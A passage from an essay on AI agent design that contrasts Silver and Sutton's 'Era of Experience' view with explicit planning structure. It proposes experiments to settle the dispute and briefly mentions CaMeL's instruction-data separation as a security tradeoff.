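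David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Sutton expect progress to come instead from agents' own experience. In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), they argued that in fields such as mathematics and coding, developers were close to exhausting what agents can learn from human data. They want agents to learn over months or years from the results of their actions. A health assistant's reward might depend on its user's sleep and heart rate, not on whether a person thought its advice sounded good. Such an agent might also discover better ways to reason than those it copied from people.

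On this view, a hand-written plan library is one more piece of human knowledge for agents to outgrow. But Silver and Sutton also think developers have neglected reinforcement learning's older methods for exploring and for estimating long-term value.

### What would settle the dispute

To find out whether ignoring the older research did any harm, researchers could take a sample of failed agents and check how many of the failures a published method from the 1990s would have prevented, and what drawbacks it would have had. Counting citations could only show whether developers read that research.

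Researchers could test whether explicit structure still helps by giving two groups of agents the same language model and computing budget. One group would have explicit goals, a planner and rules for dropping plans. The other would instead use that computing for more training or longer reasoning. The researchers would then repeat the comparison with stronger models. A steadily shrinking advantage for the structured agents would support Silver and Sutton, while a constant advantage would support their critics.

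The evidence so far is mixed. Newer models often plan without the prompts that AutoGPT's scaffold supplied, so training has replaced that piece of structure. Training may not replace CaMeL's separation of instructions from data as easily, because attackers can adapt to whatever a model has learned to resist. The comparison would have to count harmful actions as well as completed tasks, because CaMeL completes slightly fewer tasks than an undefended agent but is the safer design.
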